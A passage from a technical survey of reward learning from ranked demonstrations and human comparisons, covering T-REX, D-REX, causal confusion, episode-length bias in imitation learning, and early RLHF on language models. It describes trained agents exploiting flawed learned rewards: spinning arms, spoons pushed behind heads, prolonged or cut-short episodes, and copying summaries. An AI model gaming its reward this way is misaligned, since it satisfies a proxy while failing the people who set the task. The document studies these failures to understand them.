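Brown and colleagues also tried demonstrations by human novices, ranked by game score. T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, both of which involve mazes.

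### Rankings that contain mistakes

Most of these experiments used a perfect ranking, which people rarely produce. Brown and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeatedly swapping adjacent demonstrations in the ranking of the worst Hopper demonstrations. Performance held up well until about 15% of all pairs were in the wrong order.

The online workers made more mistakes than that in most games. They watched two videos side by side and picked the better performance, or said they weren't sure. The researchers took the majority of six answers for each pair and dropped pairs without a clear winner. The agents still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

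The accuracy of the ranking did not reliably predict how well the agent performed. With 63.0% of pairs in the right order, the Beam Rider agent did slightly better than with the true ranking, while the Pong agent had 79.6% in the right order and did much worse than with the true ranking. Some ordering mistakes are probably harmless, such as confusing two runs of nearly equal quality.

In a third experiment, Brown and colleagues ranked the robot demonstrations without a judge, by when the learning agent produced them, assuming that later runs were better. In HalfCheetah, the agents trained on these rankings covered 51.4, 54.9 and 154.7 units in the three tests, compared with 46.9, 61.6 and 143.4 for the true ranking. In principle, then, one could learn a reward by watching a beginner practise, as long as the beginner improved as steadily as the demonstrating agents did.

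### Rankings from added noise

Often only a few demonstrations of similar quality are available, with no record of anyone learning the task. In a second 2019 paper, Brown and colleagues introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), a method that produces a ranking from these demonstrations alone.

D-REX first trains a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning. The policy then performs the task many times, taking a random action at each step with a fixed probability, called the noise level. For Atari, the noise levels were 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with 20 runs at each. For the robots, there were 20 levels with five runs at each. D-REX ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, doesn't compare runs at the same level, and passes the rankings to T-REX.

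The method assumes that the clone is clearly better than random behaviour and that more noise makes it worse. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability b, and there are many actions to choose from. At noise level n, the expected share of wrong actions is

1 − b(1 − n).

If b is 0.8, the clone errs in 20% of its steps without noise, 60% at a noise level of 0.5, and 100% at a level of 1. This calculation counts wrong actions, not the reward lost, but in the experiments performance fell almost steadily as noise increased.

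The noise also indicates which features of a state matter. Features that become rarer as noise increases are probably good, and features that become more common are probably bad. If a feature is equally common at every noise level, the reward model can ignore it.

### When a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator

The D-REX paper also proves a condition under which the trained policy must outperform the demonstrations. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The features can be complicated, such as the outputs of a neural network's inner layer. Let J\* be the expected return of the best possible policy and J_D the average return of the demonstrations, both under the true reward. The trained policy beats the demonstrations if

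J\* − J_D > d + 2e / (1 − γ).

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall. On the right, e is the learned reward's largest error in any state, γ is the discount factor, and d is the largest difference, across all features, between the expected discounted feature totals of the best policy and the trained policy.

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no return can exceed 100. If the learned reward is never off by more than 0.01, the last term is 2. With d equal to 3, the trained policy is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator if the demonstrator's return is more than 5 below the optimum. If the error reaches 0.5 in some state, the last term is 100, and the theorem gives no guarantee because the demonstrator can't fall short of the optimum by more than 100.

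The condition is easiest to satisfy when the demonstrator is bad, because a bad demonstrator leaves more room for improvement. Nobody can check it in practice, since the shortfall, e and d all depend on the unknown true reward or its best policy. A large error in the learned reward at one state is also enough to void the guarantee, even if the trained policy never visits that state.

Rankings make the learned reward more accurate because each comparison narrows the range of possible weights, as in the wall-touching example. Brown and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of all policies never leaves more candidate rewards than knowing only the best policy does. They also estimate that a comparison chosen at random rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so seven comparisons would eliminate 99% of the wrong candidates and ten would eliminate 99.9%.

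That estimate is too optimistic for D-REX, and the paper states that one can't draw such comparisons at random in practice. Runs that differ mainly in their amount of noise tend to differ in the same ways, so many comparisons between them probably rule out the same candidates.

### How well D-REX worked

Brown and colleagues gave D-REX one demonstration for each robot task and ten for each Atari game. D-REX outperformed the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, including both robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper. On HalfCheetah, its return was 972.9, compared with 187.7 for the demonstration. On Hopper, it did not outperform GAIL.

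Before training the policy on Atari games, both T-REX and D-REX use a function to map each learned reward to a value between 0 and 1. Every step then gives a positive reward, which can create survival bias, the tendency to prolong an episode whatever the task. To check for this, Brown and colleagues also trained agents on a reward of 1 for every step. The D-REX column again shows the best of three training runs.

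| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, an agent trained only on the constant reward beat the best demonstration and reached about three quarters of the D-REX score. Success in these games is therefore weak evidence that D-REX inferred the player's aims well. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence. A player can make these two games last by doing nothing, so the agent learned almost nothing from the constant reward, while D-REX still beat the demonstrations.

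D-REX ran into the same problem, with some agents sitting at the start screen and collecting small rewards indefinitely. To prevent this, D-REX added four runs in which the player does nothing and ranked them last. This adds a little human knowledge about the task.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, criticize D-REX for using only the order of the noise levels, not their size. They prove that if three runs have increasing noise and the predicted returns of the first and third are fixed, the loss is lowest when the second return is halfway between them. Noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100% would thus lead to the same predicted returns as 0%, 1% and 100%, although 1% noise hardly affects most policies. The proof treats the three returns as independent numbers, but a real network computes them from states that the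 runs share, which limits the problem somewhat.

SSRR first estimates how performance falls as noise increases and fits an S-shaped curve to the estimates. It then trains the reward model so that each run's total reward matches the curve. On three robot tasks, the learned rewards had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 with the true reward. D-REX's correlations were 0.85 on HalfCheetah, 0.62 on Ant and about zero on Hopper.

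Part of SSRR's gain came from better data. SSRR adds noise to a policy from a different imitation method, and when Chen and colleagues gave D-REX the same noisy runs, D-REX's correlation on Hopper rose to 0.88. On Ant it fell to 0.20, so the gain there came from the new loss. SSRR also worked on a real robot arm, which learned a table tennis stroke from five mediocre demonstrations and returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrator.

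### Features that merely go along with the ranking

A reward model can order runs correctly by rewarding a feature that accompanies good behaviour in the data but does not make it good. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem, which they call causal confusion, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies the same diagnosis to language models and gives response length as an example of such a feature.

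Tien and colleagues produced demonstrations much as D-REX does, by adding noise to a policy, but they started from an expert policy and ranked the runs by their true returns. The largest data sets had 52,326 comparisons, all of them correct. The learned rewards predicted between 93% and 98% of new comparisons correctly, and yet the policies trained on them did badly:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
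|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (touch a target with a two-jointed arm) | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding (bring food to a person's mouth) | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching (scratch a spot on a person's arm) | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failing policy earned a higher return under the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failures.

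In the feeding task, most runs approached the mouth from the front, so in most of the data, moving the spoon towards the back of the head also brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward kept increasing after the spoon had passed the mouth, so the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and even behind it.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the data, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight, which did little harm at ordinary speeds. Reinforcement learning then pushed the arm to speeds far beyond any in the data, where the speed term outweighed everything else in the learned reward.

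Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the Reacher policies. Brown and colleagues had similarly covered up the score in Atari games. But this requires someone to know in advance which inputs are irrelevant. It also didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which a reward model needs.

Missing inputs also reduced performance. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. Ranking mistakes were also more harmful than the Hopper experiment suggests. In one test, performance fell even though the simulated judge had mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs.

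These results are consistent with T-REX's success on HalfCheetah. With enough comparisons, Tien and colleagues also learned a reasonable reward for that task, and they point out that its true reward depends on essentially one feature, forward speed. The success of T-REX and D-REX on robots whose only goal was to run is weak evidence that they would work on tasks where success depends on several things at once.

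T-REX and D-REX may be especially exposed to this problem because they finish learning the reward before they train a policy on it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained new HalfCheetah agents on fixed, previously learned rewards in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. The new agents did worse as the quality of the agent that supplied the clips for learning the reward increased. This is probably because a good agent's clips contain few of the clumsy movements a new agent starts with, so the learned reward for those movements is close to guesswork. The result favours demonstrations of mixed quality, which T-REX and D-REX both use.

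### Attempts to correct the confusion

Tien and colleagues tried two remedies. One penalized the policy for leaving the kinds of states in the reward model's training data, which made the results worse. The other kept collecting comparisons from the current policy, as Christiano and colleagues had done. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted comparisons well, but the policy was still poor. They describe this second test as preliminary, and it doesn't outweigh the Atari experiments in which new comparisons did help.

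One can also try to detect the problem before using a policy. T-REX produces a single reward function, although many others would fit the ranking about as well. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) keep most of the reward network fixed and sample 100,000 versions of its last layer, favouring those that fit the ranking. This takes about five minutes on a laptop. A policy that scores well under some versions and very badly under others is suspect. The check can still miss a misleading feature if all the versions reward it.

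Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds to provoke reward confusion. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Since successful runs end with the agent standing still at the goal, a reward model may learn to reward still water. Their method selects the runs that would be most informative about the reward and sorts them into a complete ranking. The average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7 in a world with lava to avoid, but every method failed in another world. They call their statistical evidence not particularly strong.

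A more direct approach is to ask the judge for a reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that should pick up the larger of two cubes. If the larger cube is red in every comparison, the choices alone don't show whether size or colour matters, but the reason "the cube is larger" shows that size does.

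The method represents each run as a list of numbers, and a language model turns the judge's reason for preferring one run into a list of the same length. Each run's reward can then be split into a part that lies in the direction of the reason and a remainder. Training requires the first part to explain the judge's choice. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the remainders of the two runs to be equal, so that something outside the reason, such as colour, can't account for the preference.

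The researchers then swapped the colours. An ordinary image-based reward model now got only 17% of the picking comparisons right, far below chance, because it had learned to rely on the colour red. The stricter version reached 71% when trained on two tasks and 96% when trained on four. In a simpler test without images, adding reasons for a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy from 54% to 78%.

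All of these tests ran in simulation, with a program supplying the reasons. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect. People may also give a reason that sounds sensible but played no part in their choice, which would train the reward model on the wrong feature.

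## Episodes of unequal length in imitation learning

Episode length can correlate with good behaviour without causing it. A walking robot that stays upright for 1,000 steps has usually done better than one that falls after 200, while a robot arm that needs 1,000 steps to reach a block has usually done worse than one that needs 200. Unlike features such as colour or joint speed, length affects a sum of per-step rewards even if the reward model has no input that measures it.

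### A constant that equal-length clips cannot determine

Suppose a reward model gives behaviour A, which has T₁ steps, a return of R(A), and behaviour B, which has T₂ steps, a return of R(B). Adding a constant c to every step's reward changes the difference between the returns to

(R(A) + cT₁) − (R(B) + cT₂) = R(A) − R(B) + c(T₁ − T₂).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference. If the clips are equally long, the last term is zero, so every value of c gives the same predicted preferences and the same loss, however many equal-length comparisons we collect.

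With unequal lengths, even a small constant matters. If c is 0.01, an episode of 1,000 steps gains 10 points and an episode of 200 steps gains 2, so the difference shifts by 8. If the two episodes were tied before the shift, the model now predicts that a judge will prefer the longer one 99.97% of the time.

The constant can also reverse the goal of a task. In the corridor example, each move has a reward of -1 and reaching the dock adds 10, so docking in three moves returns 7. Adding 2 to every step makes each move worth +1. Docking in three moves then returns 13, but rolling back and forth until a time limit of 100 steps returns 100. The two reward functions make identical predictions about clips of equal length, but the second keeps the robot away from the dock.

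*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for what it calls variable-horizon tasks, in which runs from the same state can have different lengths. If all runs from a state are equally long, c raises all their returns by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

Since the comparisons don't determine c, another part of the system does. Christiano and colleagues shift their rewards to have a mean of zero. Other systems limit the network's outputs to a fixed range or add a penalty that favours small values. Knox and colleagues point out that the papers don't discuss what these choices assume about the task.

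### Comparisons that include the end of an episode

Knox and colleagues encountered the problem when they asked online workers to compare three-step clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost at least 1 point for fuel on each move, gained 50 for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Reaching the destination or hitting a sheep ended the episode. In the first 1,437 comparisons, the two clips in each pair had the same number of moves before any ending. A policy trained on the resulting reward scored −12.7 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal.

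The researchers then added clips that ended early. They took a clip that finished at the destination or the sheep, dropped its first one or two moves, and added the same number of empty steps after the end. Workers compared the shortened clip with the original. The reward model had to assign zero to the empty steps, so these comparisons showed whether one more move was good or bad. With these clips, policies were near-optimal even when the reward model learned from a tenth of the data. Removing only the early-ending clips brought the score back to −12.7.

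This remedy assumes that a judge gives no value to the time after an episode ends. Knox and colleagues doubt that this is always true, because a vehicle that finishes early could start another delivery.

They also propose a different model of what judges compare. Regret is the return an agent gives up by not taking the best action. A robot on the second square of the corridor can still achieve a return of 7, but only 5 if it first moves left, so moving left has a regret of 2 and moving right has none. Both moves have the same immediate reward of −1, so a model based on summed rewards predicts a tie, although most people would prefer the move towards the dock. If c made wandering worthwhile, moving towards the dock could become the worse move, so equal-length comparisons do contain information about c if judges respond to regret. The regret model scored 0.999 on the data where the summed-reward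 model scored −12.7. However, it requires estimating the best achievable return while the reward is still changing, which is difficult for complex tasks.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study what happens when judges choose by regret but the reward model sums rewards as usual. Ideally, the best action in every state gets a reward of zero, so a good policy neither gains nor loses by continuing. But small errors can make a loop, a series of steps that returns to its starting state, worth slightly more than zero. The policy that maximizes the learned reward then repeats the loop forever. If every loop is worth less than zero, that policy ends the episode, even in a task that should go on. Adding clips with early endings brought the rewards of the best actions closer to zero but did not remove the bias.

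Comparisons of unequal length can also produce a reward model that rewards length itself. Suppose that judges see many pairs of episodes with 1,000 and 200 steps and prefer the longer one 60% of the time, because good runs tend to last longer. A constant reward of about 0.0005 per step reproduces that percentage without any information about what happened in the episodes. If a policy then learns to prolong its episodes by 10,000 steps, it gains 5 points, and the model predicts that judges will prefer the prolonged run more than 99% of the time. The data contained only a mild preference for longer runs, and no runs of that length. This kind of error can also occur with equal-length clips, as it did when T-REX learned a reward that favored long Pong games.

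### Rewards that are always positive or always negative

Researchers who learned from demonstrations met the same problem without using comparisons. In GAIL and other adversarial imitation methods, the second network, called the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. Two formulas for turning D into a reward are common:

- −log(1 − D), which is always positive
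- log D, which is always negative

If D is 0.5, the two formulas give rewards of 0.69 and −0.69. If D is 0.9, they give 2.30 and −0.11. Both formulas rank single steps in the same order, but they have opposite effects on when an agent stops, because most implementations give zero reward after an episode ends. With positive rewards, ending an episode forfeits future reward, so the agent tends to prolong it, which is called survival bias. With negative rewards, ending an episode avoids further negative reward, so the agent tends to stop as soon as possible whatever the task, which is called termination bias.

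*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with three states. The demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator that compares the two gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2 and D = 2/3 for the move to the goal. The backward move never appears in the demonstration, so its D is 0. The positive formula turns these probabilities into rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is about 1.8 for the demonstrator and about 2.4 for the second policy, so a policy with two wasted moves scores higher than exact imitation.

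*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) extends the argument to longer tasks. It assumes a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for each of the demonstrator's actions and nothing for any other. An agent that follows the demonstrator to the last step before the goal and then alternates between right and wrong actions receives more reward than the demonstrator whenever the discount factor exceeds 0.618, and typical values are close to 1.

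The effect also appears in practice. On a simulated moon-landing task, *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that GAIL sometimes hovered at the landing site instead of landing. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a learner on 600 human demonstrations of a simulated robot arm, where the task was to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. The learner failed completely when it used the positive formula without correction.

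On tasks where staying alive is the goal, the same bias looks like successful learning. Kostrikov and colleagues trained the one-legged Hopper with a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 at every step. Without using any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's return and outperformed behavioural cloning, which did use them.

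### A direct test of the bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tiny tasks that isolate the bias. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until the 10-step limit, or move from the second state to a third, which ends the episode. Every state has a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep alternating, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode as soon as it can.

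Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third had the opposite results. A researcher who tested only one implementation on one task could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about GAIL.

The preference method of Christiano and colleagues ranged from expert to random performance across training runs. It compared clips of equal length, which always have equal returns in these tasks, so the answers contained no information and the reward model kept its initial values. Whether the agent continued or stopped depended on the network's random initialization.

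### Learning a reward for the time after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by learning a reward for the time after an episode ends, instead of assuming that this reward is zero. They add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. An extra input to the discriminator indicates whether the agent is in this state, and the discriminator learns the state's reward from the demonstrations and the policy's own runs. If demonstrators regularly finish and the policy doesn't, the discriminator associates the absorbing state with expert behaviour and gives it a high reward.

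The absorbing state makes every run infinitely long. If γ is the discount factor, adding a constant c to the reward at every step, including those after the end, raises every return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so the shift no longer makes stopping better or worse. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks from the human demonstrations that had previously been useless.

The correction works less well if an episode can end in several ways, because success and failure lead to the same absorbing state. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. They also tried a neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for steps that resemble the demonstrator's and negative for others. If the agent loops through right and wrong actions, the penalties offset the gains, and if it ends an episode early, it loses the positive rewards still to come.

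The table shows how often the trained agents completed each task, based on 20 episodes from each of three training runs. In the first two worlds, only success ends the episode. In the others, opening the wrong door or touching lava also ends it.

| Grid world | Positive reward | Negative reward | Learned absorbing-state reward | Neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal in an empty room | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
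| Fetch a key, unlock a door, reach the goal | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Open the red door out of four | 0% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| Open the red door, then the blue one | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| Reach the goal without touching lava | 0% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

With four doors, the absorbing-state method succeeded 26% of the time, about as often as an agent that opens a door at random. It seems to have learned that opening a door is good, but not which door to open. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the comparison may understate the original's performance. The advantage of neutral over negative rewards is small given how few runs there were.

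Neutral rewards did much worse than positive rewards on standard robot tasks where episode length varies. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on a scale where 1 is expert level. The neutral formula scored about zero on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, while the positive formula scored 1.10, 1.01 and 1.07. On HalfCheetah, whose episodes all have the same length, all eight formulas scored about 1.1.

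Kostrikov and colleagues had already suggested that such failures happen because the discriminator easily recognizes a clumsy policy early in training. Nearly all neutral rewards are then negative, so the agent learns to fall over before it learns to walk. The argument by Jena and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes an agent that can already act like the demonstrator.

Engineers still choose the sign of the reward by hand. *HuMBLE* (2026), a locomotion system, adds a constant positive reward to every step to discourage early endings. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse for robot arms whose episodes end on success. It subtracts the largest reward in the demonstrations and clips the result so that every reward is negative, because otherwise the arm could earn more by never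 finishing. Both choices are sensible, but they require the designers to know whether the task should end quickly.

### Why one library blocks such tasks

The documentation for the imitation library warns users against variable-horizon environments. By default, the software stops with an error if someone tries to train GAIL, the related method AIRL, or a preference-based reward model in such an environment. It doesn't block behavioural cloning or DAgger, which learn from single steps and so can't exploit the length of an episode.

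The main reason is that such endings reveal part of the task, which is also why Christiano and colleagues removed them. In CartPole, where an episode ends when a pole falls over, and in MountainCar, where it ends at the top of the hill, a learner needs only one bit, the sign of the reward. If longer episodes are better, any constant positive reward will work. A method that happens to favour the right sign can then beat a better method that has no such bias.

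According to the documentation, absorbing-state rewards only let every method exploit the ending rule equally well, which does not solve the problem. The library recommends fixed-length episodes, and a sister project called seals supplies fixed-length versions of common robot tasks. Users can override the error, for instance to study the bias or when the ending rule is trivial compared with the task. For example, if a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and its episode ends when it falls over, exploiting that rule still leaves it nearly everything to learn.

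This is good advice for comparing algorithms. It is less useful for building a system whose job includes deciding when to stop.

### Remedies for a text generator

A language model ends its own text by choosing the end token. Of these remedies, fixing the length would not work, because some questions need one word and others need several pages. A program could pad short answers with blank tokens up to a limit, but if the blanks get no reward, adding a constant to the reward for every real token still favours long answers when the constant is positive and short ones when it is negative.

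A learned reward for the blanks would work like an absorbing-state reward. It would also have the weakness seen in the four-door task, since a complete answer and one that breaks off mid-sentence would lead to the same blanks. The reward for the end token could distinguish the two answers, because the state at that point includes the entire text.

Language models avoid this problem when they are trained, as is standard, with a single score for the finished response. Adding c to every response's score changes no comparison, however long the responses are. If each token has its own reward, adding c to every reward can change comparisons between responses of different lengths when the rewards are summed, but not when they are averaged.

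Even a single score for the whole response can depend on its length. People who compare two responses nearly always see responses of different lengths, so their choices contain information about length. But if they usually pick the longer response, we may not be able to tell from their choices alone whether they liked its length or something it contained.

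## The first language models trained from comparisons

OpenAI trained language models on a single score per response in three projects between 2019 and 2022. The models were trained first to continue stories, then to summarize posts, and then to follow almost any written instruction. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on short clips, co-wrote all three papers.

Like the earlier work, these projects collected comparisons, used the Bradley-Terry loss to learn a reward from them, and trained a policy on that reward with reinforcement learning. But the judges now compared whole responses to the same prompt, and the policy started as a language model that could already write.

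### Continuing a story in a given style

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues began with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given 32 to 64 tokens from a book, the model continued the story for 24 more. One version was trained to write positive, happy continuations and another to write vividly descriptive ones.

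Judges saw one excerpt with four continuations and picked the best. Showing four continuations instead of two made better use of the time judges spent reading the excerpt. The researchers had also tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good judges used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model changed.

With four options, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(judge picks A) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)) + exp(r(D))],

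where r is the score from the reward model. If the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the model predicts that the judge will pick A 53% of the time. With only two options, the formula is the same as before.

The reward model started as a copy of the language model. The researchers replaced the copy's last layer, which gives a probability to every possible next token, with a new layer that gives a single number. Because the language model had already learned a good deal about language, the reward model mainly had to learn what the judges liked. This took about 5,000 choices for each style, roughly as many as Christiano and colleagues collected for one Atari game.

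### One score for the whole text

The reward model reads the prompt and the complete response and gives one score, which the policy receives only after the last token.

In the work on clips, a clip's score was the sum of its step rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that summing has an advantage, because training can spread reward over the steps that often occur in preferred behaviour. This can give the policy useful guidance at intermediate steps, which a single score for a whole response does not directly provide.

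Giving each text a single score has the advantage that there are no per-step rewards to add up, so a longer text does not gain or lose points merely because it has more tokens.

Length could hardly vary in these first experiments because judges saw each continuation cut off at a full stop between its 16th and 24th token. During reinforcement learning, a continuation with no full stop in that range got a fixed score of −1.

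### The penalty for leaving the reference model

A policy that maximizes the learned score alone soon stops writing English. One of the samples that Ziegler and colleagues print begins "These These These sound flowed instantly". They prevented this by subtracting a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The policy gives the response a probability of π(y|x), and the reference model, a fixed copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning, gives it ρ(y|x). β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy makes a response eight times as likely as the reference model does, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.08, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.2.

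The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is measured in nats.

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Suppose there are only two possible responses. The reference model writes the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and the second scores one point higher. With β = 1, the best policy writes the second response 23% of the time. With β = 0.5 it does so 45% of the time, and with β = 0.1 over 99.9% of the time. When the penalty is weak, a small difference in score can override the reference model almost completely.

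The penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The judges in the story task were choosing continuations by style, so the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic. The researchers adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target of 10 nats for positive stories and 6 for descriptive ones.

Although the score is given to the whole text, the penalty is a sum over tokens, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If the policy makes each of 20 tokens twice as likely as the reference model does, the divergence term is about 14 nats, and for 40 such tokens it is about 28. Tokens that the reference model would have written anyway add almost nothing to the penalty, so it discourages unusual text much more than long text.

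The KL penalty does slightly discourage the policy from continuing where the reference model might stop. If the reference model would end the text at a given point half the time and the policy would do so only 5% of the time, the penalty for continuing is log(0.95/0.5), or 0.64 nats, before multiplying by β. With β = 0.05, this lowers the reward by only 0.03 points.

A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded for text that the judges would rate poorly. Training still kept the model close to natural language, so its output was fluent but terrible. The judges had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

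When the method worked, judges preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive stories and 86% of the time for descriptive ones. They also preferred its positive stories 77% of the time to those of a model trained on the output of an automatic product-review classifier. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

Collecting new comparisons during training did not help either, unlike in the Atari experiments. A happy or descriptive tone is probably easy enough to recognize that the reward model could learn it from the original model's texts alone.

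### Summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They used up to 60,000 choices for each source.

The trained models mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. However, they copied selectively. Their summaries opened with the first three words of the post in 28% of all cases, but in only 0.2% of cases where the post began with a word such as "hi" or "so".

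Judges preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But a simpler method, copying the first three sentences of the source, did better. Judges preferred the model's summary to those sentences for only 45% of posts and 40% of articles.

The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the judges were instructed to penalize invented information but not copying. In the researchers' own check, the copying model's summaries were accurate in 26 of 30 cases from one source and 29 of 30 from the other, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries.

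The second explanation is that some judges worked quickly by checking whether a summary was copied. Researchers agreed with judges on only about 40% of the four-way choices and with each other on about 60%, where guessing would give 25%. The reward model could learn only what the judges rewarded, as in Atari Pong, where the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring.

For summaries, though, a model trained with fresh comparisons beat one trained only on comparisons of the original model's texts in about 65% of cases. But collecting comparisons continuously made it hard to monitor the judges, because the reward model might already have been trained on a careless judge's answers by the time anyone noticed. The paper recommends collecting comparisons in large batches and retraining between batches.

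### Better judges for the same task

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed that advice and put much of their effort into the judges. The researchers trained the judges, answered their questions in a shared chat room, paid them by the hour and dismissed the weakest. Before seeing a post and comparing two summaries of it, a judge wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. Judges agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other.

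The final data set had 64,832 comparisons of two summaries and took thousands of hours of judges' time. That was far more than an Atari game had needed, partly because judges had to read posts of up to 512 tokens.

The policies had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained each one to imitate human-written summaries. The resulting supervised model was both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference model. The reward model also began as a copy of the supervised model, and they trained it with the ordinary two-way Bradley-Terry loss. They then shifted its scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and set β to 0.05 for reinforcement learning.

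Judges preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons reached about 70%, and it copied no more than its supervised counterpart. It also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, despite having trained only on Reddit posts.

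Stiennon and colleagues' judges also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. The researchers read the 20 cases out of 143 where this preference was strongest and found the judges' reasons sensible. In 13 of them the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article, probably because news sites write these summaries as highlights to go with a headline. Some of the odd results from 2019 may therefore reflect bad reference summaries as well as careless judging.

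The researchers lacked the resources to spend the same amount of human time on writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate, so the paper does not compare the two approaches. The experiment shows that training on comparisons improved on the summaries Reddit users happened to write, but not whether making comparisons was the best use of the judges' time.

### Optimizing the score too far

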